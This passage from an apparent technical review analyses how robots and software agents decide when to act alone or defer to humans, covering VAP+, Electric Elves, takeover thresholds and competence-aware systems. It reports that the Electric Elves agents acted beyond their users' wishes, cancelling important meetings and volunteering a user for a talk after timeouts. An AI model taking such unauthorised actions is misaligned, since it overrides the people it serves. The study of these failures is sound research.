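Real operators differ from the average, so Robinson also ran the algorithm on data from one operator who had performed poorly. This operator's cost by hand was 120.1 seconds, 40 per cent above the average. The best plan for this operator had a cost of 48.3 seconds, and Robinson calls it a "radically different intervention schedule".

His own plans contradict this. The weak operator's best plan differs from the average operator's only in that the weak operator places the tool by hand. The two sets of plans differ more at the manual end, where VAP+ first automates the sweep for the average operator and target identification for the weak one. But at four of the seven levels, including the two where the best plans fall, both operators have the same plan, so one can see how well each of these plans works for each operator.

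| Plan | Average operator | Weak operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 85.9 s | 120.1 s |
| Best for the weak operator (level 3) | 47.1 s | 48.3 s |
| Best for the average operator (level 4) | 42.2 s | 48.5 s |
| Robot does everything (level 7) | 50.7 s | 50.7 s |

The weak operator takes only 0.2 seconds (0.4 per cent) longer with the plan made for the average operator, so in this case the designer could have measured only the average operator with almost no loss of time. But the average operator takes 4.9 seconds (12 per cent) longer with the weak operator's plan.

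The loss was small because the weak operator's worst subtasks were ones that the average plan had already given to the robot. This person took 107 seconds to identify the target, about three times the average, and 67 seconds to choose how to compute the sweep, about five times the average. If costs simply add up, the loss from a wrong operator model is

Loss = Σ |rᵢ − hᵢ|, summed over the wrongly assigned subtasks,

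where rᵢ is again the robot's cost and hᵢ is this operator's true cost. A wrong model therefore does serious damage only when it leads to a wrong assignment *and* the two agents differ widely at that subtask. Automating target identification alone cut the weak operator's cost by 41.4 seconds. If the average plan had left that subtask to the operator, a mistake about this person would have cost far more than 0.2 seconds.

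Small differences may not be worth acting on. *Conjugated Capabilities* (2025) recommends allowing a tolerance when comparing a person's measured abilities with a task's demands, because people sometimes exceed their assessed limits. With a tolerance of even one second, levels 3, 4 and 5 would count as equally good for the weak operator.

Differences between operators can be much larger when one is in the room and the other is not. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) simulated a robot that asks one of two people to fix its failures. The on-site operator took 10 to 50 seconds and the remote one 40 to 90. The time limit was between 50 and 100 seconds, depending on urgency. When failures were assigned at random, repairs met the limit 78 per cent of the time. They met it 95 per cent of the time with a planner that estimated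 each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, and updated the estimates after every repair. In one representative run, the estimates settled after about 20 failures.

Part of that gain came from using the better operator more. Judging by the averages, the remote operator's share of the failures fell from about half to a little over a quarter. If that operator had still succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, this shift alone would have raised the team's rate to about 88 per cent. The rest of the gain came from choosing failures that better suited the remote operator, which raised that operator's success rate to 82 per cent. The on-site operator never missed a limit in the simulation, so only the planner's penalty for uneven workloads kept it from sending every failure to that person.

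A planner can also be wrong about what people do, not just how well they do it. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people played a computer game in which a robot was meant to help them with a task. One version of the robot had planned for only a few high-quality human actions. When a player made a mistake and went back to the toolbox, this robot got stuck repeating itself. Two versions that allowed for more varied behaviour recovered and helped, and no player preferred the first version. This kind of error stops the robot from being useful, which a table of task times doesn't capture.

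### The convexity proof

Robinson offers a proof that the greedy rule produces a convex cost curve, meaning that each further automated subtask saves less than the one before, until the savings turn into losses. A planner could then stop at the first rise, confident that no higher level on the curve was cheaper. The proof rests on a formula for the effect of automating subtask i:

ΔE(S) = [μ(Aᵢ) − μ(Mᵢ)] × (probability of reaching subtask i)

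where Aᵢ is the robot's module and Mᵢ the operator's. It treats the transition probabilities as fixed while the algorithm runs. But the operator and the robot have different probabilities for every subtask in the disinfection trial, so changing who does a subtask changes the probabilities too.

For a subtask with one successor and the same failure cost for both agents, the full change in expected cost at that subtask is

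ΔE(N) = (μ_A − μ_M) + (p_A − p_M) · [E(next) − c]

The proof leaves out the second term. In the worked example, automating the finding changes the time by 5 + 0.3 × (100 − 200) = −25 seconds. The proof's formula gives +5, which has the wrong sign.

The example also contradicts the convexity result itself. Automating the finding saved 25 seconds, and then automating the spraying saved another 32. The second saving was larger because the more reliable robot reached the spraying step 80 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for the operator.

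The greedy rule still found the best plan there, but it can fail when there is a choice of routes. Suppose one route takes 50 seconds whoever does it. Another has two subtasks, each of which takes the operator 40 seconds and the robot 20. The second route takes 80 seconds by hand and 60 with one subtask automated, so automating either subtask alone doesn't make it faster than the first. The planner therefore stops at 50 seconds and misses the 40-second plan that automates both.

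Robinson adds a theorem that the greedy result is the best plan overall if, roughly, the operator's costs rise or fall steadily across the subtasks ranked by the robot's costs. Even under this condition, the argument proves only that the curve has one lowest point, not that the best of all 2ᴷ plans lies on it. He also checks an equation whose two sides should be equal at the best level. They are close for the average operator (2.47 and 2.34) but far apart for the weak operator (2.09 and 0.25).

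A simpler method avoids these problems. If the failure costs are fixed, the task graph is a small Markov decision process with two actions at each node, one for the operator and one for the robot. The planner can work backwards from the goal and choose the agent with the lower expected cost at each node. In the worked example, it compares 80 with 40 for spraying, 60 with 130 for lining up, and 160 with 123 for finding, which gives the same plan as before. It also finds the 40-second route. Seven subtasks need only 14 evaluations, and the method does not require convexity.

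This method would no longer be exact if fatigue or limited attention made the choices depend on one another. For the disinfection task, an exhaustive search would have been a more direct check, since seven subtasks allow only 128 plans, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. Robinson leaves that search to future work, so it is unknown whether 42.2 seconds was the true minimum.

### Back to picking, with 25 people

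Robinson then returned to picking to test whether VAP+ would choose the same levels as the people who had used the slider. ARNA's arm replaced the Baxter, and 25 people each did three trials. The task had five subtasks: moving the gripper over the item, rotating it, selecting the item, setting the height and grasping.

Some people rotated the gripper and then lowered it, while others lowered it first. Lowering it first tended to work better because rotating close to the item caused smaller position errors. One participant used the gripper to push the item round until it was easy to grasp. The task graph could accommodate all of these strategies, but it included only strategies that Robinson had seen people use.

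VAP+ predicted the cost of six levels in each trial, and operators then carried out the plans. Robinson reports that the average error was always below 10 per cent. His averages let positive and negative errors cancel, but the averages of the absolute errors are also between 2 and 10 per cent. The largest single error is about 21 per cent.

That accuracy is respectable, but choosing a level requires greater accuracy because the predictions for the best two levels in each trial were often less than half a second apart. The table compares the level with the lowest predicted cost to the one with the lowest measured cost.

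| Scene and trial | Lowest predicted | Lowest measured | Loss from following the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncluttered, 1 | Level 4 | Level 3 | 0.1 s |
| Uncluttered, 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | 1.1 s |
| Uncluttered, 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 | 1.5 s |
| Cluttered, 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | 1.0 s |
| Cluttered, 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 | 0 s |
| Cluttered, 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 | 1.4 s |

The prediction picked the level that performed best in one of six trials. Different people tested different levels, so some of the mismatches may reflect differences between the people. The predicted level was also only modestly worse than the best one, and in every trial it beat both the lowest and highest levels, by 0.9 to 5.9 seconds. Dividing the work clearly helped, but choosing the exact level added little, since the predicted levels averaged 14.4 seconds and always using level 3 would have averaged 14.6.

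People got better at some subtasks. Between the second and third trials, their success rate at positioning the gripper in the uncluttered scene rose from 50 to 80 per cent. Robinson concludes that the cost of the best plan fell consistently as people learned. In his predictions, however, the cost rose in the second trial, then fell in the third to slightly below its level in the first. It went from 12.1 seconds to 14.2 and then 11.5 in the uncluttered scene, and from 16.5 to 17.5 and then 16.2 in the cluttered one.

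Robinson's predicted costs for cluttered scenes contradict the claimed match with human choices. The Baxter's operators had favoured mode 3 in the easier scenes and mode 5 in clutter. Robinson reports that VAP+ found the same numbers, level 3 in the second and third uncluttered trials and level 5 in all the cluttered ones. But in every cluttered trial his predicted cost is lowest at level 2, and the figure for level 5 is 3.9 to 6.3 seconds higher.

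A change in numbering might explain the slip, although counting the six levels from either end fails to produce both of the reported matches. Mode 1 on the Baxter was full autonomy, whereas VAP+ starts from the most manual plan. Reversing the count turns level 2 into level 5, which fits the text, but it also turns the uncluttered level 3 into level 4.

Even if the numbers had matched, the plans could have differed. On the Baxter, the operator did one subtask in mode 3 and two in mode 5. With five subtasks and six levels, levels 3 and 5 leave the operator with three subtasks and one respectively, or two and four if one counts from the other end. Robinson does not list which subtasks each picking level assigns to whom. The experiment supports dividing the work, but it gives no good evidence that the algorithm reproduces people's judgement.

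### Learning how the human behaves before choosing a level

VAP+ represents the operator only by a time and a probability for each subtask, and omits how a person responds from moment to moment, which matters under shared control. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose learning a model of those responses and using it to choose a level of automation during design.

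Their example is a driver following another car on a single-lane road. The driver is a simulation built in ACT-R, a software model of human thinking that perceives, selects a rule and acts in short cycles. The method has three steps:

1. A learning program feeds the simulated driver sequences of following distances, measured in seconds of headway. It records the driver's acceleration and the rules that fired, builds a small state machine that reproduces them, and tests it on new sequences to find mistakes. With four levels of headway, the result had 13 states.
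2. The designer combines this model with models of the two cars, sensor error and the automation. A level of automation is defined by the actions available to the automation, such as warning the driver or braking.
3. A program called UPPAAL treats the situation as a game. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the driver model, the other car and the sensors do within their allowed behaviour.

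If no such strategy exists, the designer gives the automation more powers or refines the driver model, and tries again. In the case study, UPPAAL found a strategy in which the automation does not intervene when there is no hazard, warns the driver when the risk is low, and brakes when the headway or the time to collision falls below a critical limit.

Robinson's algorithm, VAP+, minimises an average, so it allows some failures if they add little to that average. Hajnorouzi and colleagues instead look for a level of automation at which a specified failure cannot happen, which makes more sense for a car than for a robot that can spray a door handle again. But an error in the operator model that might slow VAP+ by a fraction of a second could invalidate their safety guarantee.

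Hajnorouzi and colleagues intend to catch such errors by running each strategy against the full simulated driver and feeding any violations back into the learning step. They have not yet done this, and no real drivers took part. The loop would also miss differences between the simulation and real people, because it only compares the 13-state model with the simulation. The learned driver always responds the same way to a given headway and state, while a real driver might brake one day and be looking at the radio the next.

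## Office agents that had to decide when to wait for a person

VAP+ counts the seconds an operator needs for a subtask once they begin, but not the time before that, when they may be on the phone or in another building. A research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a team of assistants that managed the group's own meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong and the method developed in response.

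The assistants were software agents, but the method is relevant to robots because the decision has the same form and the mathematics is not specific to meetings. A machine can act now and risk a mistake, or it can ask a person who would decide better but may not answer, while the delay does some harm.

Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. It reached the user through a workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer, and some of these devices had a GPS receiver that reported the user's location. Its hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, but being asked constantly would have been a nuisance.

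### The first design

The first version of Friday learned from its user. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching sets of rules. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action or ask.

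Early tests went well. But when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The designers therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user had not replied within five minutes. Scerri and colleagues record four failures after this version went into round-the-clock use:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
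- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after another time-out.

The design did not account for how likely the user was to answer in time or how much the wait would harm everyone else, and the decision depends on both. More training examples might still have prevented some of these mistakes, and Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 could in theory have learned suitable rules from a very large amount of data.

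Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation, an hour to answer one on the Palm, and two days to say whether they would give a presentation. If replies arrive at a constant rate, as Scerri and colleagues assume, about 37 per cent of workstation questions are still unanswered after five minutes, compared with 92 per cent of Palm questions. The time limit therefore returned nearly every decision to Friday when a user was out of the office, including decisions it had learned not to make.

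### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, an ordered list of who holds the decision and when it passes to the next person or agent. If H is the human and A the agent, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. The first design used H(5)A every time it asked. The list can be longer and can include other people or agents.

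A strategy can also include changing a deadline, which Scerri and colleagues write as D. Friday might postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which inconveniences the other people but gives the user longer to answer. Under the strategy HDHA, Friday asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, waits longer, and then decides for itself if the user still hasn't replied.

To compare strategies, the planner needs four quantities:

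- Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever then holds it. It covers both the chance of a mistake and how bad the mistake would be.
- P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t.
- W(t) is the total cost of having left the matter undecided until time t.
- Each D has a length d, by which it moves the deadline, and a price c.

The expected utility of a strategy is the value of a decision at each moment, weighted by how likely the decision is to come at that moment:

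EU = ∫ P(t) · [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

If the human has until time T and the agent then decides at once, this becomes

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

If the agent postpones the deadline at time s, the cost of waiting until some later time t changes from W(t) to

W(s) + [W(t − d) − W(s − d)] + c

The first term is the loss already incurred. In the bracketed part, the clock restarts d minutes earlier, when waiting caused less loss, and c is the loss from making the change.

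### A late meeting in numbers

Suppose a meeting is due to start and the user is not there. A decision by the user is worth 10 and one by Friday is worth 4, because Friday is more likely to be wrong. The user has a 50 per cent chance of replying in each five-minute period, and for simplicity any reply arrives at the end of the period. The total penalty for keeping the others waiting is 1 after five minutes, 3 after ten, 7 after fifteen and 15 after twenty. It keeps accelerating in the same way for an hour and then stops growing.

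If Friday asks and takes the decision back after ten minutes, there are three possible outcomes. The user replies in the first period with probability 0.5, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The user replies in the second with probability 0.25, which is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Otherwise Friday decides, which is worth 4 − 3 = 1. The expected utility is

0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.5

The other strategies work out as follows.

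| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 4.0 |
| Ask, take back after 5 minutes | 6.0 |
| Ask, take back after 10 minutes | 6.5 |
| Ask, take back after 15 minutes | 6.25 |
| Ask and never take back | −2.0 |
| Ask, postpone, take back after 20 minutes | 7.6 |

In the last row, Friday waits five minutes and, if there is no reply, moves the start of the meeting to ten minutes after the original time, which carries a penalty of 1. Friday incurs that penalty only half the time, because the user has otherwise already answered. Postponing is worthwhile in this example if the penalty is below 3.25.

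Friday should take the decision back when another five minutes of waiting would lose more than it gains on average. Each five minutes has a 50 per cent chance of replacing Friday's decision with one worth 6 more, an average gain of 3. The delay loses 1 in the first five minutes, 2 in the next five and 4 in the five after that, so Friday should stop waiting at ten minutes. If the user is away and has only a 10 per cent chance of replying in each period, waiting gains 0.6 on average and loses at least 1, so Friday should decide at once if it cannot postpone.

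The same reasoning explains a result that Scerri and colleagues prove more generally. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, the balance between waiting and acting never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. Taking the decision back from the person makes sense when the harm starts to grow faster, a reply becomes less likely, or the agent's own decision improves.

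They also show that no strategy is best in every situation. The table gives some of their estimates for Friday. The last two strategies in it both end with Friday deciding.

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
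| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers result from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. Comparing the second and third rows is more useful. When the user is away, asking is worth a lot before a small meeting where the user has an active part, but nothing before a large one where the user only listens.

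### Seven months of meetings

The revised Friday chose its strategies with a Markov decision process. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states, which included who held the decision, whether the user had replied, the time relative to the meeting, the user's location and the number of previous postponements. In each state Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. The solution specified an action for every state, so Friday could change its strategy when the user left the office.

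Users could also set limits. Some prohibited their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others prohibited Friday from acting alone in certain situations. A user who knows they will always answer when they are in their office as a meeting starts might do this for those times. Scerri and colleagues added these constraints because users may know more about their own reliability than the designer does, but can't be expected to express it as a table of probabilities. This supports Robinson's view that operators know things about themselves that a planner leaves out. However, no user supplied enough constraints to determine the whole strategy, and even the ten constraints from all users combined left most of the choices to the software.

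Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and for most users Friday made at least half of those changes without asking. Group members sent very few emails about delays. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four earlier failures happened again, and that the remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

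This is good evidence that the system was usable, but weaker evidence that its decisions were close to optimal. The designers were among the users, there was no comparison group, and the paper does not report how often users disagreed with what Friday had done. The designers also guaranteed one of the improvements in advance by giving a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which rules out 50 postponements regardless of how good the rest of the model is.

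The formula's predictions matched the strategies that the Markov decision process chose, with one slight discrepancy. But Scerri and colleagues got this match only by ignoring two postponements at the start of four of the six strategies they compared. Both calculations also relied on the designers' estimates of how users behave, so their agreement can't show that the estimates were right.

To test how much errors in the costs would matter, they varied the weights in the model and counted the states in which Friday would ask. Small changes made little difference near the values they had chosen, but elsewhere the policy sometimes changed sharply. As the cost of making others wait rose, Friday at first asked more often and then less often. Asking is most useful when this cost is moderate, because a wrong guess by Friday does little harm when the cost is low, and Friday can't risk getting no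 reply when it is very high.

A Markov decision process was not always necessary. The group also used auctions to choose speakers for its research meetings, and Friday had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the team leader. These decisions were so similar that three lines of code with one fixed strategy closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the Markov decision process.

Users adapted to the software as well. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. The model predicted users' movements from their past behaviour and did not account for Friday's effect on that behaviour. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday posted their locations on a web page. A retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), calls the deployment successful, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures,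 lists the case under the title "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

Assistants built on language models now raise the same problem. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting, which is close to Friday's mistake with the division director. They propose transfer-of-control strategies as one way to decide when such an agent should act, ask or return control, but say the models must still account for uncertainty about whether a person is available.

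### From meetings to robots

Some robots wait whenever a step needs a person. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, describes an arm that maintains an experiment bay. When it reaches a step such as removing a shielding blanket, it tells the person and waits safely until they are ready. This is reasonable if nothing gets worse during the wait. The researchers were more concerned about what happens afterwards, because the person may forget to secure a fastener or put a tool down at a slightly different angle. The robot therefore rechecks an item's position before using it if the last check was too long ago.

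Waiting is less acceptable for a robot that has to keep working. Scerri and colleagues applied their formula to an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, who had tested four ways of controlling robots, from direct steering to full autonomy, with varying degrees of operator neglect. Neglect reduced performance less when the robots were more autonomous. Scerri and colleagues represented neglect as a lower chance of a reply, and direct steering as a strategy that leaves the decision with the human forever. Their calculated curves had roughly the same shape as the measured ones. But they chose the decision qualities after seeing the results, so the match shows that the formula can describe robots, not that it can predict how they will perform.

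In Electric Elves, the chance of a reply depends on where the user is, and Friday can only react to it. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presents a planner for robots that can also try to raise that chance. The planner combines Markov models of the task when the robot acts alone, the task when a person operates the robot, and the operator's attention. The robot can ask the operator for more or less attention while it keeps working. The operator can take control only when attentive, and a request may fail to get their attention.

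The first example is a robot arm that puts small and large objects in a box. On its own, the arm succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts with small objects and 50 per cent with large ones. When a person operates it, the rates are 95 and 75 per cent. Each step takes 10 units of human effort if the operator is attentive at the end of it, and 5 if not.

With one object of each size on the table, the fastest policy has the robot request attention immediately and start on the small object while it waits. Once attentive, the operator picks up the large object first. If the planner minimizes only effort, the robot never requests attention and keeps trying until everything is in the box.

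Fu and Topcu also compute compromises between speed and effort, where neither can improve without making the other worse. In one that gives speed four times the weight of effort, an attentive operator still picks up the last small object, but the robot simultaneously tells them they can stop paying attention. If that attempt fails and the operator has looked away, the robot finishes the job. This is sensible because the operator is more useful for large objects. The robot needs an average of two attempts to pick up a large object, and the operator needs 1.33. For a small object, the robot needs 1.18 and the operator 1.05.

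The second example is a simulated mobile robot on a grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand. On sand, it reaches the intended square 65 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with an operator. On pavement, the rate is 95 per cent either way. The operator's attention can be low, moderate or high, and the operator can take over only when it is high. To get help on the sand, the planner therefore has to start sending requests before the robot gets there.

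This improves on a fixed chance of a reply, but Fu and Topcu assume that somebody has already measured how the operator's attention changes. They also point out that, in their model, boredom and tiredness do not affect how well the operator drives. They tested the planner only on these constructed examples, with no human operators.

### When asking is worth the cost

Fu and Topcu's robot plans ahead for attention. Two later papers address what should happen at a single moment when the machine has control and the person might do better. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) model a cooperative takeover as a game in which the person and the machine both minimise the same total cost. At each step, either can do nothing or act to transfer control. The person has more authority because only they can take over without the other's agreement.

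Let S be the saving, meaning how much lower the expected future cost would be with the person in control. Let h be the cost of a takeover to the person, such as the effort of switching attention, and let p be the probability that the takeover actually happens. There are then three options:

- Leaving the machine in control saves nothing and costs nothing extra.
- Attempting a takeover costs h and saves S with probability p, so it gains p · S − h on average.
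- A handoff that the machine also requests is certain to work. It costs a further amount a, so it gains S − h − a.

Attempting a takeover is therefore at least as good as leaving the machine in control when

p · S ≥ h, or equivalently p ≥ h/S

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) builds on this rule and adds a way to estimate p from a person's behaviour. The rule also works for systems whose state takes several numbers to describe, such as a drone's height and vertical speed. S, h and a then become matrices.

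In both papers, p is the probability that a person overrides a machine that has not requested a handoff, not the probability that they answer a question. The same arithmetic applies to a robot asking for help if the request costs h whether or not anybody responds, and if an unanswered request does the robot no other harm. The robot should then ask when the probability of a response times the saving exceeds h. The late meeting followed the same rule, since each extra five minutes was worth waiting if the chance of a reply times 6 exceeded the extra cost.

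Suppose a response saves 6 and asking costs 2, so asking is worthwhile if the person responds more than a third of the time. A designer who assumes a response probability of 0.5 expects each request to gain 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1 and programs the robot to ask. If the true probability is 0.2, the result is 0.2 × 6 − 2 = −0.8, an average loss of 0.8 per request. The robot would do better to carry on alone, even though the person is better at the task and the designer has measured both the saving and the cost correctly.

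The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the designer assumes 0.2 and the true value is 0.5, the robot never asks. It gives up an average gain of 1 each time it could have asked, and it doesn't collect the replies that would reveal the error.

In the example, a guaranteed handoff gains 4 − a, so it beats leaving the robot in control whenever a is below 4. If a is 1, it gains 3, even though an ordinary request loses 0.8. Banik and Hovakimyan's plain-language summary of their 2026 theorem misses this case because it keeps the robot in control whenever S is below h/p, which is 10 here. Comparing all three options directly is safer.

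They also derive a second threshold, h/(h + a), and describe it as the lowest override probability at which human intervention is cost-effective. That description is too broad, because passing the threshold means only that there is some saving for which an attempted takeover would be the best of the three options. The saving at a given moment may still be too small. If h and a are both 2, the threshold is 0.5, so a person with an override probability of 0.6 passes it. But if the saving is only 1, the attempt costs 2 and gains 0.6 on average.

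Banik and Hovakimyan tested the 2026 method on a simulated small drone that had to descend to a target height. The simulated person brought it down faster but at greater cost. The override probability was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Who has control | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Planner switches between them | 40.5 |
| Person throughout | 43.2 |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 |
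| Person whenever the error is large | 55.3 |

The planner's cost was 6 per cent lower than the person's and 11 per cent lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which do not fit these totals. Switching whenever the error was large did worse than never switching, because this rule left out both the cost of a takeover and the chance that it would fail. But the planner was given the exact override probability at every step, so the simulation does not show what happens when the designer's estimate is wrong.

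The override probability can change who the planner puts in control. In a simpler example from 2025, the person again controlled the system better but at greater cost. The planner left the machine in control throughout when the probability was 0.4, but had the person take over near the start when it was 0.7.

Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that this probability can't be measured directly and may vary with time and the situation. They suggest that it reflects a mismatch between what the person and the machine want, and would rise to 1 if their aims matched perfectly. Electric Elves gives a reason to doubt this, because its users presumably wanted their meetings to go well but still took an hour on average to answer the Palm.

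Their 2026 solution estimates the probability from behaviour, by counting how often the person overrides the machine when it has control and has not requested a handoff. But a person who sees that the machine is doing well has no reason to override it. The count could therefore make a careful operator look inattentive, and lead the planner to predict no help when the machine gets into trouble. It would be better to count only situations where a takeover was worthwhile, although the planner would first have to identify them. A delivery robot can instead learn from people's responses what it may do alone.

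An accurate estimate of how likely a person is to reply can become wrong once the robot starts using it, because that likelihood depends partly on how many other requests the person has to answer. Scerri and colleagues planned each decision separately, but noted that sending many decisions to one user makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. When a fleet of driverless taxis calls the same few people, the requests form a queue.

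## A delivery robot that learns what it may do alone

Friday, the office agent, had to estimate whether its user would answer in time. A delivery robot can also estimate what the answer will be. If the operator has approved the last twenty requests to open a certain kind of door, another request would probably waste their time. If they have refused all twenty, the robot may as well ask them to open the door themselves.

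*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a planning method and tried it in simulations of robot delivery and autonomous driving. A *competence-aware system* starts with little freedom, records how the operator responds, and uses the record to choose a level of autonomy for each action in each situation.

### Three models and four levels

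The system combines three models:

- The *domain model* is a Markov decision process that describes the robot's surroundings, its possible actions, and their results and costs. For a delivery robot, it covers the corridors, doors and road crossings on the way to the right room.
- The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and the cost of using each. It also contains the *autonomy profile*, written κ, which gives the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation.
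- The *feedback model* gives the probability of each response from the operator, the cost to the operator of helping, and the likely result if the operator takes over.

The delivery robot has four levels. In the table, T(s′) is the probability that the robot's own action leads to state s′, and H(s′) is the probability that the operator's action does.

| Level | What the operator does | Probability of reaching s′ |
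|---|---|---|
| None | Does the action | H(s′) |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | P(approval) · T(s′) + P(disapproval) · [s′ = s] |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | P(silence) · T(s′) + P(override) · H(s′) |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | T(s′) |

The term [s′ = s] is 1 if the robot stays where it was and 0 otherwise, so a refusal leaves the robot in front of the door. The table contains all four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, override and silence.

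To plan with these models, the system pairs each state s with the level l that the robot has just used, and each action a with the level m at which to do it. The lowest expected cost of finishing the delivery is then

V(s, l) = minimum over pairs (a, m) with m ∈ κ(s, a) of [ c(s, l, a, m) + Σ P(s′ | s, l, a, m) · V(s′, m) ]

where c combines the cost of the action, the cost of the level and the cost to the operator. This is the usual equation for a Markov decision process, except that the planner may consider only levels in the autonomy profile. A designer can therefore write a law into the profile, such as a ban on autonomous driving in school zones, and no saving in cost will make the planner break it.

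The state includes the previous level because that level can affect what the operator does next. An operator who has been watching the robot may be less likely to override it. The designer can also add a small penalty for changing levels, so that the robot does not keep switching back and forth.

The first level, at which the operator does the action, prevents a deadlock. If the robot could only ask for approval and the operator always refused, it would stay at the door forever.

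Basich and colleagues define the system's competence, for a given action and situation, as the level that would have the lowest expected cost if the robot knew exactly how likely the operator was to give each response. *Best level* is a clearer term, because the level depends on more than how well the robot does the action. A robot that can open every door safely may still have a low best level if a nervous operator keeps overriding it.

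### One door, from the first request to opening it alone

At doors and crossings, the delivery robot may at first use only the first two levels. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives costs for a driving simulation that also work for a door. The operator's effort costs 10 for doing the action, 2 for answering a request and 1 for supervising. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. This example leaves out the robot's own effort and assumes that after a refusal the operator opens the door, at the usual cost of 10.

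If the robot estimates the chance of approval as p, asking has an expected cost of 2 + (1 − p) × 13. If it estimates the chance of an override as q, opening the door under supervision has an expected cost of 1 + q × 10. Opening it unsupervised has a cost of 0.

A simple estimate of p is (approvals + 1) / (requests + 2), which starts at 50 per cent and moves towards the observed approval rate. The robot can estimate q from overrides in the same way. The real system uses a statistical model that also generalises across similar situations, but counting is enough to show how the estimates change.

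| What has happened so far | Latest estimate | Cheapest permitted level | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% approval | Verified | 8.5 |
| 8 requests, all approved | 90% approval | Verified | 3.3 |
| Operator permits supervised opening | 50% override | Verified | 3.3 |
| 8 supervised openings, no override | 10% override | Supervised | 2.0 |
| Operator permits unsupervised opening | None needed | Unsupervised | 0 |

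The third row shows why the robot has to experiment. The robot has no data on overrides yet, so it estimates that supervised opening will cost 6. If it always chose the level with the lowest estimated cost, it would keep asking at every door. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*. The robot sometimes picks a neighbouring level at random, and if its profile does not include that level, it asks the operator for permission to add it.

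Exploration also protects against giving up too early. If the operator had refused the first request, the estimated chance of approval would have dropped to one third and the expected cost of asking would have risen to about 10.7. Without exploration, the robot would then leave the next such door to the operator and never discover that the refusal was a mistake.

This sequence does not depend on what happens to the door. Basich and colleagues assume that the domain model is accurate enough wherever the operator lets the robot act, so the robot updates its estimates of the operator but not of its own abilities. In the delivery version, an unsupervised robot receives no feedback. Gated exploration can add a level to the profile but has no step for removing one, so the robot will keep trying to open the door alone even if the hinges later rust.

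### What the convergence proof guarantees

A system is *level-optimal* if it uses the best level in every state. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system becomes level-optimal in the limit of infinitely many operator responses. By the law of large numbers, the robot's estimates approach the true probabilities of those responses. Once another response is no longer expected to improve the choice of level, the robot stops exploring and uses the lowest-cost level in its profile.

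The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes a single operator whose probability of giving each response in a given situation never changes. The set of levels the operator would ever permit is also fixed, and the robot must be able to reach the best level one step at a time without leaving that set. The robot must also keep getting responses in every situation, including rare ones.

Even then, the proof has a weak step. It shows only that the robot has some chance of getting permission for the best level before it stops exploring. Because the method has the robot stop after a finite time, the robot could settle one level too low.

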